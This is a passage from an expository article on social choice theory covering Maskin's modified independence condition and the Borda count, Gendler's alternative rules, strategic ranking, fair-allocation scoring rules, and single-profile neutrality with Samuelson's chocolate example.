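| Neutrality | A Borda count with bonus points for one alternative |
| Positive responsiveness | A tie among all alternatives at every profile |
| Ranking consistency | A rule by Gabriel Gendler, for three alternatives |
| Continuity | A rule that differs from the Borda count only at certain Borda ties |

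### The proof for three alternatives

The proof first shows that x and y must tie whenever their Borda scores are equal. Given anonymity and MIIA, the social ranking of x and y depends only on the shares of voters who rank x two places above y, one place above, one place below and two places below. Call these shares p₂, p₁, p₋₁ and p₋₂. The Borda scores are equal when

2p₂ + p₁ = p₋₁ + 2p₋₂.

In four simple cases, symmetry alone forces a tie. The rankings in each row have equal shares of the voters.

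| Rankings | Why x and y tie |
|---|---|
| x, y, z; y, z, x; z, x, y | If x were above y, relabelling would also put y above z and z above x |
| x, z, y; z, y, x; y, x, z | The same argument applies to the reverse cycle |
| x, z, y; y, z, x | Exchanging the labels x and y gives the same two rankings |
| x, y, z; z, y, x | Exchanging the labels leaves all four shares the same |

Every Borda tie between x and y becomes a mixture of these four cases after some voters move z from the top of their ballots to the bottom, or from the bottom to the top. Under MIIA, these moves don't change the social ranking of x and y. For example, suppose three voters rank x, z, y; five rank y, z, x; two rank x, y, z; and two rank z, x, y. Six of these twelve ballots form two copies of Condorcet's profile, and the other six divide equally between x, z, y and y, z, x.

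Maskin cannot combine these parts directly by ranking consistency, because it applies only to social rankings without ties. He therefore changes a tiny share of the ballots in each part so that every part ranks x first, y second and z third. By ranking consistency, the whole population then ranks x first. A different set of tiny changes makes the whole population rank y first. As both sets of changes shrink to zero, x and y must tie by continuity.

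Suppose that the Borda count ranks x above y at some profile but the rule does not. If we gradually turn supporters of x into supporters of y until the Borda scores of x and y are equal, then by positive responsiveness the rule ranks y strictly above x. This contradicts the tie already established.

The argument is shorter if voters may submit only the three rankings in Condorcet's profile. Two of them put x directly above y, and the third puts y two places above x. x and y tie when exactly two thirds of voters prefer x, so by positive responsiveness x ranks higher if and only if more than two thirds prefer it. On this domain, a voter's preference between x and y determines the number of alternatives between them, so MIIA and IIA are equivalent and the Borda count satisfies Arrow's condition.

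### Rules other than the Borda count

Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules for three candidates that satisfy unrestricted domain, MIIA, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness and the Pareto condition but can contradict the Borda count. The rules are based on the division of the six possible rankings into two cycles, shown in the first two rows of the table of ties. If a voter ranks x one place above y or two places below it, the voter's ranking is in the first cycle; otherwise it is in the second. A rule can therefore use the cycles without violating MIIA.

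Gendler's rule calculates x's Borda lead over y separately for the voters in each cycle. It multiplies each lead by the sum of 2 and that cycle's share of the electorate, then adds the results. In his example with 31 voters, 19 rank x one place above y, 8 rank it two places below y, and 4 rank it one place below y.

| | First cycle | Second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Number of voters | 27 | 4 |
| Borda lead of x over y | 19 − 2·8 = 3 | −4 |
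| Weight | 2 + 27/31 | 2 + 4/31 |

The Borda count ranks y above x by one point, since 3 − 4 = −1. Gendler's rule ranks x above y, because the weighted sum is 3/31, which is positive. Merging groups changes the two cycles' shares and therefore the weights, so a rule of this kind can violate ranking consistency.

This freedom disappears with four or more candidates. For that case, Gendler (2024) proves in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* that, with finitely many voters, the only rules satisfying unrestricted domain, MIIA, anonymity and neutrality are the Borda count, its reverse and the rule that always ties all candidates. Adding the Pareto condition leaves only the Borda count, for both finite and infinite electorates. Ranking consistency and continuity need not be assumed.

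The proof uses transitivity to derive other ties from symmetrical ones. The twelve-voter example shows how. Candidate x is two places above y on three ballots, one place above on four and two places below on five. The Borda count ties x and y, but Gendler's three-candidate rule puts y ahead. With a fourth candidate, w, the same differences between x and y can arise as follows. A positive number means the first candidate in the column heading is ranked higher.

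| Voters | Ranking | x against w | w against y | x against y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | x, w, y, z | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| 3 | y, w, x, z | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 1 | w, y, z, x | −3 | +1 | −2 |
| 1 | y, z, x, w | +1 | −3 | −2 |
| 1 | x, y, w, z | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| 1 | w, x, y, z | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| 1 | x, y, z, w | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| 1 | w, z, x, y | −2 | +3 | +1 |

Between x and w, each difference occurs on as many ballots as its opposite. The differences +1 and −1 occur on four ballots each, and the others on one each. Exchanging x and w therefore changes nothing that the rule can use to rank them, so they tie. For the same reason, w and y tie. By transitivity x and y tie, and by MIIA and anonymity they also tie at every other four-candidate profile with the same differences between x and y.

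With four or more candidates, anyone who accepts MIIA, the Pareto condition and equal treatment of voters and candidates, and who wants a complete and transitive ranking at every profile, has to accept the Borda count.

Maskin left open how far his theorem extends to finite electorates. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend it using a new condition in place of continuity, which requires that a small change in voters' preferences not affect the social ranking too much. Maskin also conjectured that the theorem holds if voters can be indifferent and tied alternatives share their points, and Jeremiah Kim proved this for three alternatives in 2023.

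### Saari's intensity condition

The mathematician Donald Saari had proposed essentially the same condition, called intensity of binary independence, in the 1990s. It requires that the social ranking of two candidates depend only on how each voter ranks them and on how many candidates the voter places between them. For a fixed set of candidates, this is the 2025 form of MIIA. The textbook chapter *Explaining the Impossible* discusses Saari's condition in connection with Arrow's theorem. Maskin's contributions are the argument from exchangeability and a characterisation that does not assume that a rule awards points.

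Saari's case for the Borda count also rests on symmetry. Dana Mackenzie summarised it in a 2000 *SIAM News* article, quoted on the critical web page *Prof. Donald G. Saari and his (sometimes wrong or wrongheaded) statements*. If Condorcet's profile should produce a tie, one should choose a method based on positions, and if two exactly opposite ballots should produce a tie, one based on pairwise comparisons. Only the Borda count is based on both positions and pairwise comparisons. For instance, if a rule gives 2 points for first place, s for second and 0 for third, the ballots x, y, z and z, y, x give 2 points each to x and z and 2s to y, so all three tie only if s = 1. The four basic ties in Maskin's proof are likewise two Condorcet cycles and two pairs of opposite ballots.

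Supporters of majority voting can accept that Condorcet's profile is a tie by itself but deny that such ballots should cancel out in a larger electorate. Suppose two voters rank y, x, z and one ranks x, y, z. Both the Borda count and majority voting put y first. Now add six voters who form two copies of Condorcet's profile. Each candidate gains 12 Borda points, so y still wins the Borda count. But under majority voting x now beats both y and z by five votes to four, because four of the six new voters prefer x to y. Supporters of Borda think balanced ballots have changed the result for no reason, while supporters of Condorcet consider those four preferences as genuine as any others. Mathias Risse takes Condorcet's side in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, where he rejects both Saari's objections to majority rule and his case for the Borda count.

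### Whether MIIA excludes spoilers

Maskin argues that MIIA is strong enough to exclude spoilers, which his 2025 article defines as follows. Suppose everyone ranks candidate A last and B finishes above C. A is a spoiler for B if C overtakes B once some voters move A to first place and change nothing else. No voter ranks A between B and C before or after the move, so under any rule that satisfies MIIA, B still finishes above C and A is not a spoiler in this sense.

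However, the definition does not cover moves to the middle. In the two-profile Borda example, y wins when everyone ranks z last, but x wins if the 45% move z up to second place. Maskin answers that z takes no first places from y, since nobody ranks z first, and that z's new position is evidence of a stronger preference for x over y. But if z had not run, y would have beaten x by 55% to 45%. Since y also beats z head-to-head, z is a spoiler in Holliday and Pacuit's sense. An earlier draft, *Arrow's Theorem, May's Axioms, and Borda's Rule* (Maskin 2022), describes spoilers more loosely, in terms of voters who rank A "low" or "high". If second place out of three counts as high, the Borda count has spoilers by that description too.

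In the profile where x wins, every voter ranks z directly below x, as if z were a slightly inferior copy of x. A party could take advantage of this by nominating weak copies of its own candidate. Suppose a share p of voters rank x first, then k copies of x, then y, while everyone else ranks y first, then x, then the copies. Under the Borda count, x beats y if

p(k + 1) > 1 − p.

A party with 45% of the vote needs only one copy to win, and a party with 10% needs nine. The Borda count can thus reward a party for running similar candidates, whereas plurality voting penalises it. The intensity argument does not justify x's victory in such cases, because it assumes exchangeability, which is reasonable only for someone with no information about the alternatives. Anyone who knows that z is a copy of x also knows that z's position reveals little about the gap between x and y.

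### Strategic ranking

A ballot does not show whether a voter has placed z between x and y sincerely. Suppose that all voters in the last example consider z the worst candidate. The 45% can still make x win by submitting x, z, y. If the 55% respond by submitting y, z, x, the scores per hundred voters are 210 for y, 200 for z and 190 for x. The original winner, y, is first again, but z finishes second even though everyone considers z the worst. IIA prevents this tactic, but MIIA permits it because voters control how many candidates they rank between x and y, the number that serves as evidence of how strongly they prefer one to the other.

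Defenders of the Borda count reply that every democratic rule is open to some manipulation. According to WhyDoMath's *From Impossibility to Possibilities*, Saari proved that the Borda count minimises the likelihood that strategic voting is useful. That likelihood depends on how probable each profile is, and keeping it low does not limit the damage when an opportunity for strategic voting does arise. Maskin also cites a result by Martin Barbie, Clemens Puppe and Attila Tasnádi that the three rankings in Condorcet's profile form essentially the only three-alternative domain on which the Borda count is immune to manipulation.

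Strategic ranking does not arise in welfare economics, and Maskin observes that preference intensities are central there, even for those who think they have no place in elections. But an analyst who applies the Borda count to policies must choose which to list, and adding variants of one policy can change how the count ranks two others.

### Majorities against intensities

Nitzan and Nitzan, in *Balancing Democracy*, object that the preference intensities implicit in the Borda count take an "arbitrary form", because they depend only on rank and are the same for all voters. They also compare the costs of the Borda count and majority voting. Suppose a majority prefers y to x but x has the higher Borda score. With last place worth 0 points, the cost of following the majority is x's lead over y in Borda score divided by x's score. The cost of following the Borda count is the majority's lead in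 votes divided by the size of the majority.

Suppose 45% of voters rank x, z, y and 55% rank y, x, z, so that x has 145 Borda points and y has 110. Majority voting chooses y, a relative loss of 35/145, or about 0.24, in Borda points. The Borda count chooses x, a relative loss of 10/55, or about 0.18, in pairwise support, so it does better here. In expectation over all profiles and pairs, however, Nitzan and Nitzan find majority voting superior to the Borda count. They also find plurality voting superior to majority voting, even though plurality voting is vulnerable to vote splitting.

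The first measure depends on how many points last place is worth. If it is worth 1 point instead of 0, x has 245 points and y has 210, and the loss from majority voting falls to 35/245, or about 0.14. Majority voting is then the better choice in this example, although the change of scale does not affect the Borda ranking.

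## Independence for allocations of goods

Maskin's condition counts the alternatives ranked between x and y. This does not help when a group divides goods such as flour and oil, because infinitely many divisions usually rank between any two. Economists who judge such divisions use another kind of information about preferences, which IIA also excludes.

An alternative is now an allocation, which gives each person a bundle of goods. Each person cares only about their own bundle and prefers more of any good to less. An indifference curve is the set of all bundles that a person finds as good as a given one. Take the bundle (2, 8), which has 2 units of the first good and 8 of the second. For someone who values only the total number of units, the curve through this bundle also passes through (5, 5). For someone who values the product of the two quantities, the curve passes through (4, 4). With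 three or more goods, the curve becomes a surface.

Under IIA, a rule can depend on how much each person has, unlike under the neutrality conditions that Paul Samuelson attacked for ignoring this. But when the rule compares two allocations, the only information about preferences it can use is which of the two each person prefers. It cannot use the shape of anyone's indifference curves, which the standard tests of fairness depend on.

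### Envy and equivalent shares

An allocation is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates how this criterion conflicts with IIA, using an example from the economist Marc Fleurbaey. In allocation S, Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. Allocation T moves one apple and one orange from Bob to Ann. Suppose that in each of two profiles, Ann and Bob value apples and oranges at the same fixed rates as each other, but that these rates differ between the profiles.

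| Value of an apple and an orange | Ann's bundle in S | Bob's bundle in S | Ann's bundle in T | Bob's bundle in T | Envy-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 7 | 104 | 104 | 120 | 88 | S |
| 7 and 9 | 88 | 120 | 104 | 104 | T |

A society that favours envy-free allocations would rank S above T in the first profile and T above S in the second. Ann prefers T and Bob prefers S in both profiles, so IIA requires society to rank S and T the same way in both. Testing S for envy requires only one profile, but the test compares S with a third allocation, in which Ann and Bob have swapped bundles.

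Absence of envy is not enough to rank allocations. If the group throws everything away, nobody envies anyone, but everyone would rather have something. In 1978, Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler proposed a different test, which leads to a full ranking that satisfies the Pareto condition. Let ω be the total quantities of goods. In the version Fleurbaey and Maniquet present in *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare* (2011), a person's score is the fraction λ that makes them indifferent between their own bundle and λω. Society prefers the allocation whose lowest score is higher. If the lowest scores are equal, it compares the second-lowest scores, and so on.

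Suppose the total is (10, 10) and B values the sum of the two goods. The table gives the scores for two possible preferences of A.

| | Allocation X | Allocation Y |
|---|---|---|
| A's bundle | (2, 8) | (5.8, 5.8) |
| B's bundle | (8, 2) | (4.2, 4.2) |
| B's score | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| A's score if A values the square root of the product | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Lowest score in that case | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| A's score if A values the sum | 0.50 | 0.58 |
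| Lowest score in that case | 0.50 | 0.42 |

If A values the square root of the product, (2, 8) is as good for A as (4, 4), and Y wins by 0.42 to 0.40. If A values the sum, (2, 8) is as good as (5, 5), and X wins by 0.50 to 0.42. A prefers Y and B prefers X in both cases, so the reversal violates IIA.

### Why fair-division theory has positive results

Economists have found many attractive rules for selecting fair allocations, whereas Arrow's approach led mostly to impossibility results. Hal Varian argued in 1974 that this was because a theory of fairness only has to pick out good allocations, while Arrow asked for a ranking of all of them. Fleurbaey, Suzumura and Tadenuma (2002), in *The Informational Basis of the Theory of Fair Allocation*, reply that dividing allocations into fair and unfair ones already ranks them, on two levels. They argue that the rules succeed mainly because they violate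 IIA.

They prove that a two-level ranking satisfies IIA only if it counts the same allocations as fair whatever people's preferences are. Suppose one allocation gives everything to person 1. Person 1 prefers it to every other allocation, and anyone else prefers any allocation that gives them something. These preferences are the same in every profile, so IIA fixes how society compares this allocation with each of the others. If it is fair, any allocation that is unfair in one profile must be unfair in all of them, and the same argument holds with "fair" and "unfair" swapped.

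If the rule must also select only efficient allocations and treat people alike, it has to approve every allocation in which one person gets everything, and no others.

Varian's explanation is still partly right, because a two-level ranking requires less information than a full one. One well-known rule approves the allocations that could result if everyone started with an equal share and traded at market prices. To apply it, society needs to know only each person's marginal rate of substitution at their bundle. This is the slope of their indifference curve there, or the rate at which they would just be willing to exchange a little of one good for the other. At (2, 8), the rate is four units of the second good for one of the first if A values the product of the two quantities, and one for one if A values their sum.

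However, a two-level ranking cannot satisfy the full Pareto condition, since it treats all unfair allocations as equally bad even when everyone prefers one to another. Serge-Christophe Kolm asked why anyone would want to know the 193rd best alternative. Fleurbaey and Maniquet answer that the best allocations are often not feasible, for example because the government can use only simple taxes, so it must choose among the others.

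### Arrow's theorem with ordinary economic preferences

Economists can assume that people want more goods, so they do not need a rule that covers every conceivable ranking of allocations. With a single good, this assumption leaves only one possible profile (Bordes, Hammond and Le Breton 2004, *Social Welfare Functionals on Restricted Domains and in Economic Environments*), so IIA has no content.

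Arrow's conclusion holds again when there are two or more goods. Georges Bordes and Michel Le Breton proved in 1989 that IIA and the Pareto condition imply a dictator even if everyone is self-interested and has continuous, convex preferences (a mixture of two bundles is at least as good as the worse of them). The dictator's preferences prevail over all allocations that give everyone something. *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, a 2002 survey by Le Breton and Weymark, concludes that some version of the impossibility typically holds for social rankings in economic settings, except when alternatives lie along a single line and preferences have a single peak.

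The proof uses triples of allocations that each person could rank in any order. A person could rank the bundles (2, 8), (4, 4) and (8, 2) in any order, for example, because none of them contains more of both goods than another. By Arrow's theorem, each such triple has a dictator. Overlapping triples must have the same dictator, and chains of them connect the rest of the allocations.

### How much of the curve society needs

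Fleurbaey, Suzumura and Tadenuma (2003), in *Arrovian Aggregation in Economic Environments*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2005, ask how much information about indifference curves would avoid this result. The weakest condition they consider allows a rule to use whole curves. Write I(xᵢ, Rᵢ) for the curve through person i's bundle in allocation x. If, for every person i,

I(xᵢ, Rᵢ) = I(xᵢ, R′ᵢ) and I(yᵢ, Rᵢ) = I(yᵢ, R′ᵢ),

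then society must rank x and y the same way in both profiles. Fleurbaey calls this "weak independence" elsewhere, but it is different from Baigent's condition. Bengt Hansson proposed it in 1973 and Pazner in 1979.

The stronger conditions apply when only part of each curve stays the same and nobody's preference between x and y changes. The table shows which of them are compatible with the Pareto condition and a complete, transitive social ranking.

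| Information allowed, besides preferences between x and y | Can avoid a dictator? | Can treat everyone alike? |
|---|---|---|
| None (IIA) | no | no |
| Slopes of the curves at the two bundles | no | no |
| Parts of the curves within a fixed distance of the two bundles | yes | no |
| Parts of the curves within the total goods needed for x or y | no | no |
| Points where the curves cross a fixed ray from zero | yes | yes |
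| Whole curves | yes | yes |

The rows are ordered roughly from less information to more, but some can't be compared. A single point on a ray can be enough when a long stretch of the curve is not, so it matters which part of the curve society may use.

Knowing the indifference curves within a fixed distance ε of each bundle is barely enough to avoid a dictator. In Fleurbaey and colleagues' example, society follows person 1 unless both of person 1's bundles lie on curves that stay entirely within ε of zero, in which case person 2 decides. Person 2 therefore has a say only when person 1 would have almost nothing in either allocation.

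Treating everyone alike is impossible with this information, however large ε is. An example with ε = 1 uses the bundles a = (10, 1), b = (20, 1), c = (1, 10) and d = (1, 20). From best to worst, one type of person ranks them b, d, c, a, and another ranks them d, b, a, c. The two types can have the same indifference curves within one unit of each bundle and differ only farther away. The notation (b, a) means the allocation that gives b to person 1 and a to person 2.

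1. If both people are of the first type, equal treatment requires society to tie (b, a) with (a, b), and (d, c) with (c, d).
2. If person 2 is instead of the second type, the ties remain, because the curves near these bundles are the same and person 2 still prefers b to a and d to c.
3. Both people now prefer (b, a) to (d, c), and both prefer (c, d) to (a, b).

By the Pareto condition, (b, a) is ranked above (d, c), and (c, d) above (a, b). With the two ties, these rankings form a cycle. For a larger ε, one can multiply all the quantities by ε.

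The fourth row of the table allows society to use the curves throughout a box just large enough to contain the total goods in either allocation. If everyone has only the first good in both allocations, this gives society no more information than IIA allows, because the box is a line and each curve meets it only at the person's own bundle. The Pareto condition links all other allocations to ones of this kind, so the restriction applies to them too. Enlarging the box by a fixed factor does not help, because in the one-good case it is still a line.

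In the example with X and Y, the box is 10 by 10 and contains every point needed for the scores. Fleurbaey and colleagues (2002) note that the box is sufficient if society ranks only allocations that use up one fixed total. The difficulty arises because society must also rank other allocations.

The scoring rule needs only the point where each person's indifference curve crosses the ray from zero through the total bundle of goods, or through some other fixed reference bundle. It satisfies the Pareto condition and treats everyone alike. Fleurbaey and colleagues thus show that a rule can meet both conditions with little information about preferences, provided that someone specifies a reference bundle from outside.

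Like IIA, all the conditions in the table are interprofile. A rule that copies person 1's preferences at some profiles and person 2's at others can violate even the weakest of them.

### The case for using indifference curves

Fleurbaey (2007), in *Social choice and just institutions*, argues that Arrow reached an impossibility only by making unreasonable demands, and that fair social rankings do not require comparisons of well-being between people. The scores in the example support this. If A values the product instead of its square root, A's indifference curves and scores stay the same. The scores compare people by the share of resources that each considers equivalent to their own bundle, not by how much pleasure they get from it. This fits Fleurbaey and Maniquet's view, following John Rawls, that justice concerns resources and not subjective satisfaction.

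The curves also affect what A can complain about in X. If A values the product, the lopsided bundle (2, 8) is worth only 40% of the total to A. If A values the sum, it is worth half, just as B's bundle is worth half to B. It seems reasonable for society to treat these cases differently even though A would prefer Y in both. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, calls imposing IIA on ethical judgements "an unfortunate idea" and blames it on logical positivism's influence on the economics of Arrow's time.

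### Objections to the scoring rule

Using the curves requires more information, and people may have reason to misreport it. If A values the sum but claims to value the product, the rule chooses Y, which A prefers, instead of X. IIA would block this tactic, since A's ranking of X and Y is the same either way. Arrow's argument from observability also still has some force. The bundles (4, 4) and (5, 5) are feasible in the example, but the result about the box shows that a rule covering all allocations must use preferences about bundles that require more goods than either x or y contains.

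The choice of reference bundle can decide the outcome. Suppose again that A values the square root of the product, but let the reference bundle be (4, 16) instead of (10, 10). A's bundle in X is half of the new reference bundle, so A's score there rises from 0.40 to 0.50. B's scores stay at 0.50 and 0.42, because B cares only about the sum. X now wins by 0.50 to 0.42, although nobody's preferences have changed.

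Fleurbaey and colleagues respond that the reference need not be arbitrary, since it could express a principle of equity or be the total available. Using the total makes the ranking depend on what is available. If the group discovered 30 more units of the second good, the total would be (10, 40), which lies on the same ray as (4, 16), and X would move above Y even if nobody received any of the new supply.

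Using whole indifference curves still requires such choices. Fleurbaey and colleagues also describe a rule that scores each person by the least they could spend, at fixed prices, on a bundle they consider as good as their own. Y wins by 8.4 to 8 if both goods cost 1, but X wins by 10 to 8.4 if the second good costs 4.

A further objection is that someone with less of everything can count as better off. A scores 0.40 with (2, 8) if A values the product, while a person who values the sum scores 0.45 with (1.5, 7.5). Fleurbaey and Maniquet accept this consequence because they want to respect people's own preferences. A finds (2, 8) exactly as good as (4, 4), and the other person finds (1.5, 7.5) exactly as good as (4.5, 4.5). A rule that always counted the person with more of both goods as better off would rank A higher when they hold (2, 8) and (1.5, 7.5) but lower when they hold (4, 4) and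 (4.5, 4.5), although each person is indifferent between the two situations.

Fleurbaey (2007) argues in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma* that the fairness approach can save part of the idea that having more of everything makes a person better off. Under the scoring rule, this idea holds for bundles on the reference ray. In allocation Y, for instance, A has 58% of each good and B has 42%, and these are their scores whatever their preferences.

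The rule also gives absolute priority to whoever has the lowest score, so a tiny gain for that person outweighs any loss to people who remain better off. Fleurbaey and Maniquet find that, in their framework, even a minimal aversion to inequality leads to this priority. They add that the priority need not imply radical policies, because much depends on how society identifies the worst-off, and even free-market libertarians could find a version they accept.

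## Single-profile neutrality in place of independence

The fairness rules do not satisfy IIA but still link profiles, since they rank two allocations the same way in any two profiles where everyone's indifference curves through those allocations are the same. The economist Ian Little questioned whether a theory of social welfare needs any such link. Without one, IIA has no role, and Arrow's conclusion would have to come from conditions that apply within a single profile.

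### Little's objection

Little raised the point in 1952, in an early discussion of Arrow's book. If tastes change, he wrote, we may expect a new ordering of social states, "a new world and a new order", but the difference between the two orderings need not bear any particular relation to the change in tastes. Suppose that society ranks x above y, and then some people change their minds about z. IIA requires society to keep ranking x above y, but on Little's view society can rank all three alternatives afresh.

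Economists took this objection to support the approach of Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson. In 1938, Bergson proposed a function E that gives each allocation x a number, with a higher number for a better allocation. Samuelson developed the idea in 1947. If E gives the same number to any two allocations between which everyone is indifferent, one can write it as

E(x) = W(U₁(x), …, Uₙ(x)),

where the utility function Uᵢ represents person i's preferences by giving higher numbers to allocations that i prefers. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, Bergson and Samuelson held that E could depend on individual preferences alone, without comparing one person's utility with another's. Arrow claimed that his theorem made such a function impossible. Samuelson replied in 1967 that Bergson needed "one and only one of the 2,197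 possible patterns" of preference that three people can have over three alternatives, whereas Arrow needed a large domain.

But Samuelson had added that the one pattern could be any of the 2,197. Sen pointed out in 1977 that a method which gives a ranking for whichever pattern is the actual one has an unrestricted domain. Samuelson thus accepted a domain of many profiles but rejected any condition that relates the rankings at different profiles, which Fishburn called an interprofile condition. Arrow came to a similar view in 1983. He accepted that Bergson–Samuelson functions without a dictator exist, and took the dispute to be about whether the social rankings of different societies should be consistent with each other. The Borda count is an example of a Bergson–Samuelson function without a dictator when there are finitely many alternatives.

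Other profiles can matter even when everyone's preferences are known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Serge-Christophe Kolm's suggestion that the preferences people might have had are relevant to justifying a procedure. An analyst concerned about errors in the data also needs to know how the result would change if some preferences were different. Both are reasons to have a rule for many profiles, and perhaps to want some consistency between its results, but they do not show that IIA is the right kind of consistency.

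### Exact statement

Since IIA requires nothing of a single profile, the economists who wanted to answer Samuelson on his own terms needed a different condition. Take one profile and its social ranking R. Single-profile neutrality requires the following for all alternatives x, y, z and w. If, for every person i,

- x Rᵢ y if and only if z Rᵢ w, and
- y Rᵢ x if and only if w Rᵢ z,

then x R y if and only if z R w, and y R x if and only if w R z. In other words, if each person's preference between x and y matches their preference between z and w, society must rank the two pairs alike.

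Feldman and Serrano (2008), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, call neutrality the natural replacement for IIA. IIA compares the social ranking of the same pair of alternatives across profiles, while single-profile neutrality compares the rankings of different pairs within one profile. Neutrality in this form is an intraprofile condition and passes the recombination test.

Majority voting satisfies the condition because it only counts how many people prefer each member of a pair, but the Borda count violates it. If person 1 ranks x, y, z and person 2 ranks z, x, y, the Borda scores are 5 for x, 4 for z and 3 for y. Person 1 prefers both x and y to z, and person 2 prefers z to both, yet the Borda count puts x above z and z above y. The Borda count does satisfy the neutrality condition that Campbell and Kelly used, which only requires a rule to treat all alternatives alike.

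Single-profile neutrality also implies Pareto indifference, the condition that society is indifferent between two alternatives whenever everyone is. If everyone is indifferent between x and y, each person ranks x against y the same way as y against x. Single-profile neutrality then requires society to do the same, so society must be indifferent between x and y.

### The theorem for two people

Feldman and Serrano prove that with two people, very little disagreement is enough to make one of them a dictator. They use the strong Pareto condition, under which society ranks x above y if at least one person prefers x to y and nobody prefers y to x. An example of such disagreement is the same profile, in which person 1 ranks x, y, z and person 2 ranks z, x, y.

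1. By the Pareto condition, society ranks x above y.
2. Person 1 prefers x to z and y to z, and person 2 has the opposite preference on both pairs. By neutrality, society must treat the pair x and z like the pair y and z.
3. Society cannot tie both pairs, because by transitivity x and y would then tie as well.
4. Society therefore ranks both x and y above z, siding with person 1, or ranks z above both, siding with person 2.
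5. By neutrality, society sides with the same person on every other pair where the two have opposite preferences. Where the other person is indifferent, the strong Pareto condition gives the same result.

One of the two people therefore gets their way whenever they have a strict preference. The same three alternatives show how each assumption contributes:

| Social preferences at this profile | What goes wrong |
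|---|---|
| x above y, but z tied with each of them (majority voting) | not transitive |
| x, y and z all tied | violates the Pareto condition |
| x, z, y (Borda count) | violates single-profile neutrality |
| x, y, z | person 1 is a dictator |
| z, x, y | person 2 is a dictator |

The proof also depends on how the two people disagree. If person 1 instead ranks x, z, y, majority voting ties x and z and puts both above y. This ranking is transitive and satisfies the Pareto condition and neutrality, and neither person is a dictator.

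### Larger groups and diverse preferences

Robert Parks proved a theorem of this kind for any finite number of people in 1976, and Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng independently published another that year. Fleurbaey and Mongin use Robert Pollak's clearer 1979 version. Call a single profile diverse if, for every possible profile of preferences over three labels a, b and c, X contains three alternatives that people rank exactly as they rank a, b and c in that possible profile. If the single profile is diverse, any complete and transitive social ranking that satisfies the Pareto condition and single-profile neutrality has a dictator.

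For three people, the diversity condition requires one profile over a large set of alternatives to contain all 2,197 patterns of preference over three alternatives. The many profiles that Samuelson considered irrelevant thus reappear as patterns within a single profile. This lets us derive the theorem from Arrow's by constructing a social welfare function for three labels, a, b and c. For any profile over these labels, we find three alternatives in X over which people have the same preferences, and rank the labels as society ranks those alternatives.

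- If several triples in X have the same preferences, neutrality ensures that they all give the same answer.
- Neutrality also ensures that the new function satisfies IIA, because the social ranking of a pair depends only on the pattern of preferences over it.
- The function gives complete and transitive rankings and satisfies the Pareto condition because society's ranking of X does.

By Arrow's theorem, the new function has a dictator. Neutrality extends the dictator's power to every pair in X, because each pattern of preferences over a pair occurs in some triple.

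A set of alternatives must be large to contain so many patterns. Feldman and Serrano report that Parks's version needs at least 3ⁿ alternatives for n people, which is 27 for three people and 59,049 for ten. Dividing goods can easily provide this many. Suppose that three people share a pie, that each gets 10%, 20% or 30% of it, and that any remainder goes to waste. There are 27 such divisions. If each person cares only about their own slice, Condorcet's profile appears on these three:

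| | Person 1's slice | Person 2's slice | Person 3's slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| B | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| C | 10% | 20% | 30% |

One can find any other profile of three rankings without ties in the same way, by giving each person the largest slice in the division they should rank first, and so on. The only missing patterns are those in which everyone is indifferent between two divisions, and the theorem holds without them. If person 1 is the dictator, society ranks the division (30, 10, 10) above (20, 30, 30). IIA cannot be the cause, because self-interested people who like pie have only one possible profile.

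Feldman and Serrano show that far fewer alternatives are enough if neutrality is strengthened to also cover pairs with different patterns of preference. Suppose that everyone who prefers x to y also prefers w to z, and that everyone who prefers z to w also prefers y to x. Their condition then requires society to rank w above z if it ranks x above y. So if a group prevails on one pair when everyone else opposes it, it prevails on every pair about which its members agree. The proof then needs only a triple on which such a group splits as in the last step of Arrow's proof. With three people and majority voting, Condorcet's profile over three alternatives is diverse enough.

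The kind of disagreement used for two people is not enough for three. Suppose the three people rank four alternatives in the orders a, b, c, d; c, a, b, d; and a, c, d, b. Everyone prefers a to b, and they disagree on a versus c and on b versus c. Majority voting still gives a transitive ranking, a, c, b, d, which differs from all three individual rankings. If the third person swaps a and b, majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, which is a cycle.

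### Chocolates and starvation

In 1977, Samuelson attacked single-profile neutrality with an example about dividing 100 chocolates between two people who each want as many as possible. If person 1 has all 100, most observers would think it better to give one of them to person 2. Person 2 prefers the new division, (99, 1), to the old one, (100, 0), and person 1 has the opposite preference. Their preferences are opposed in the same way when (0, 100) is compared with any other division. So if society ranks (99, 1) above (100, 0), neutrality requires it to rank (0, 100) above every other division.

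Feldman and Serrano reply that society could refuse to rank (99, 1) above (100, 0) and tie all the divisions instead, which is consistent with neutrality. They also observe that majority voting and any other procedure that counts preferences without weighing their strength satisfy neutrality, so one cannot dismiss it lightly.

Tying all the divisions works only if the two people have to share out every chocolate. If they can leave some, the Pareto condition requires society to rank (50, 50) above (40, 40). Person 1 ranks (50, 50) first, then (40, 40), then (30, 70), while person 2 ranks (30, 70) first, then (50, 50), then (40, 40). This is the profile in the two-person proof, so there must be a dictator. If it is person 2, society ranks (0, 51) above (50, 50), even though (0, 51) leaves 49 chocolates unused.

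David Mayston had published a similar objection in 1974. Suppose there are three social states:

- in x₁, person 1 is starving and person 2 is well fed;
- in x₂, both are well fed;
- in x₃, person 2 is starving and person 1 is well fed.

Each person is £1 poorer in x₂ than in the state where only the other starves. From best to worst, person 1 ranks the states x₃, x₂, x₁, and person 2 ranks them x₁, x₂, x₃. An observer who ranks x₂ above x₃ sides with person 2. Neutrality then requires the observer to side with person 2 again and rank x₁, where person 1 starves, above x₂, where both are well fed. The condition treats a loss of £1 like a loss of food because each is simply a change for the worse.

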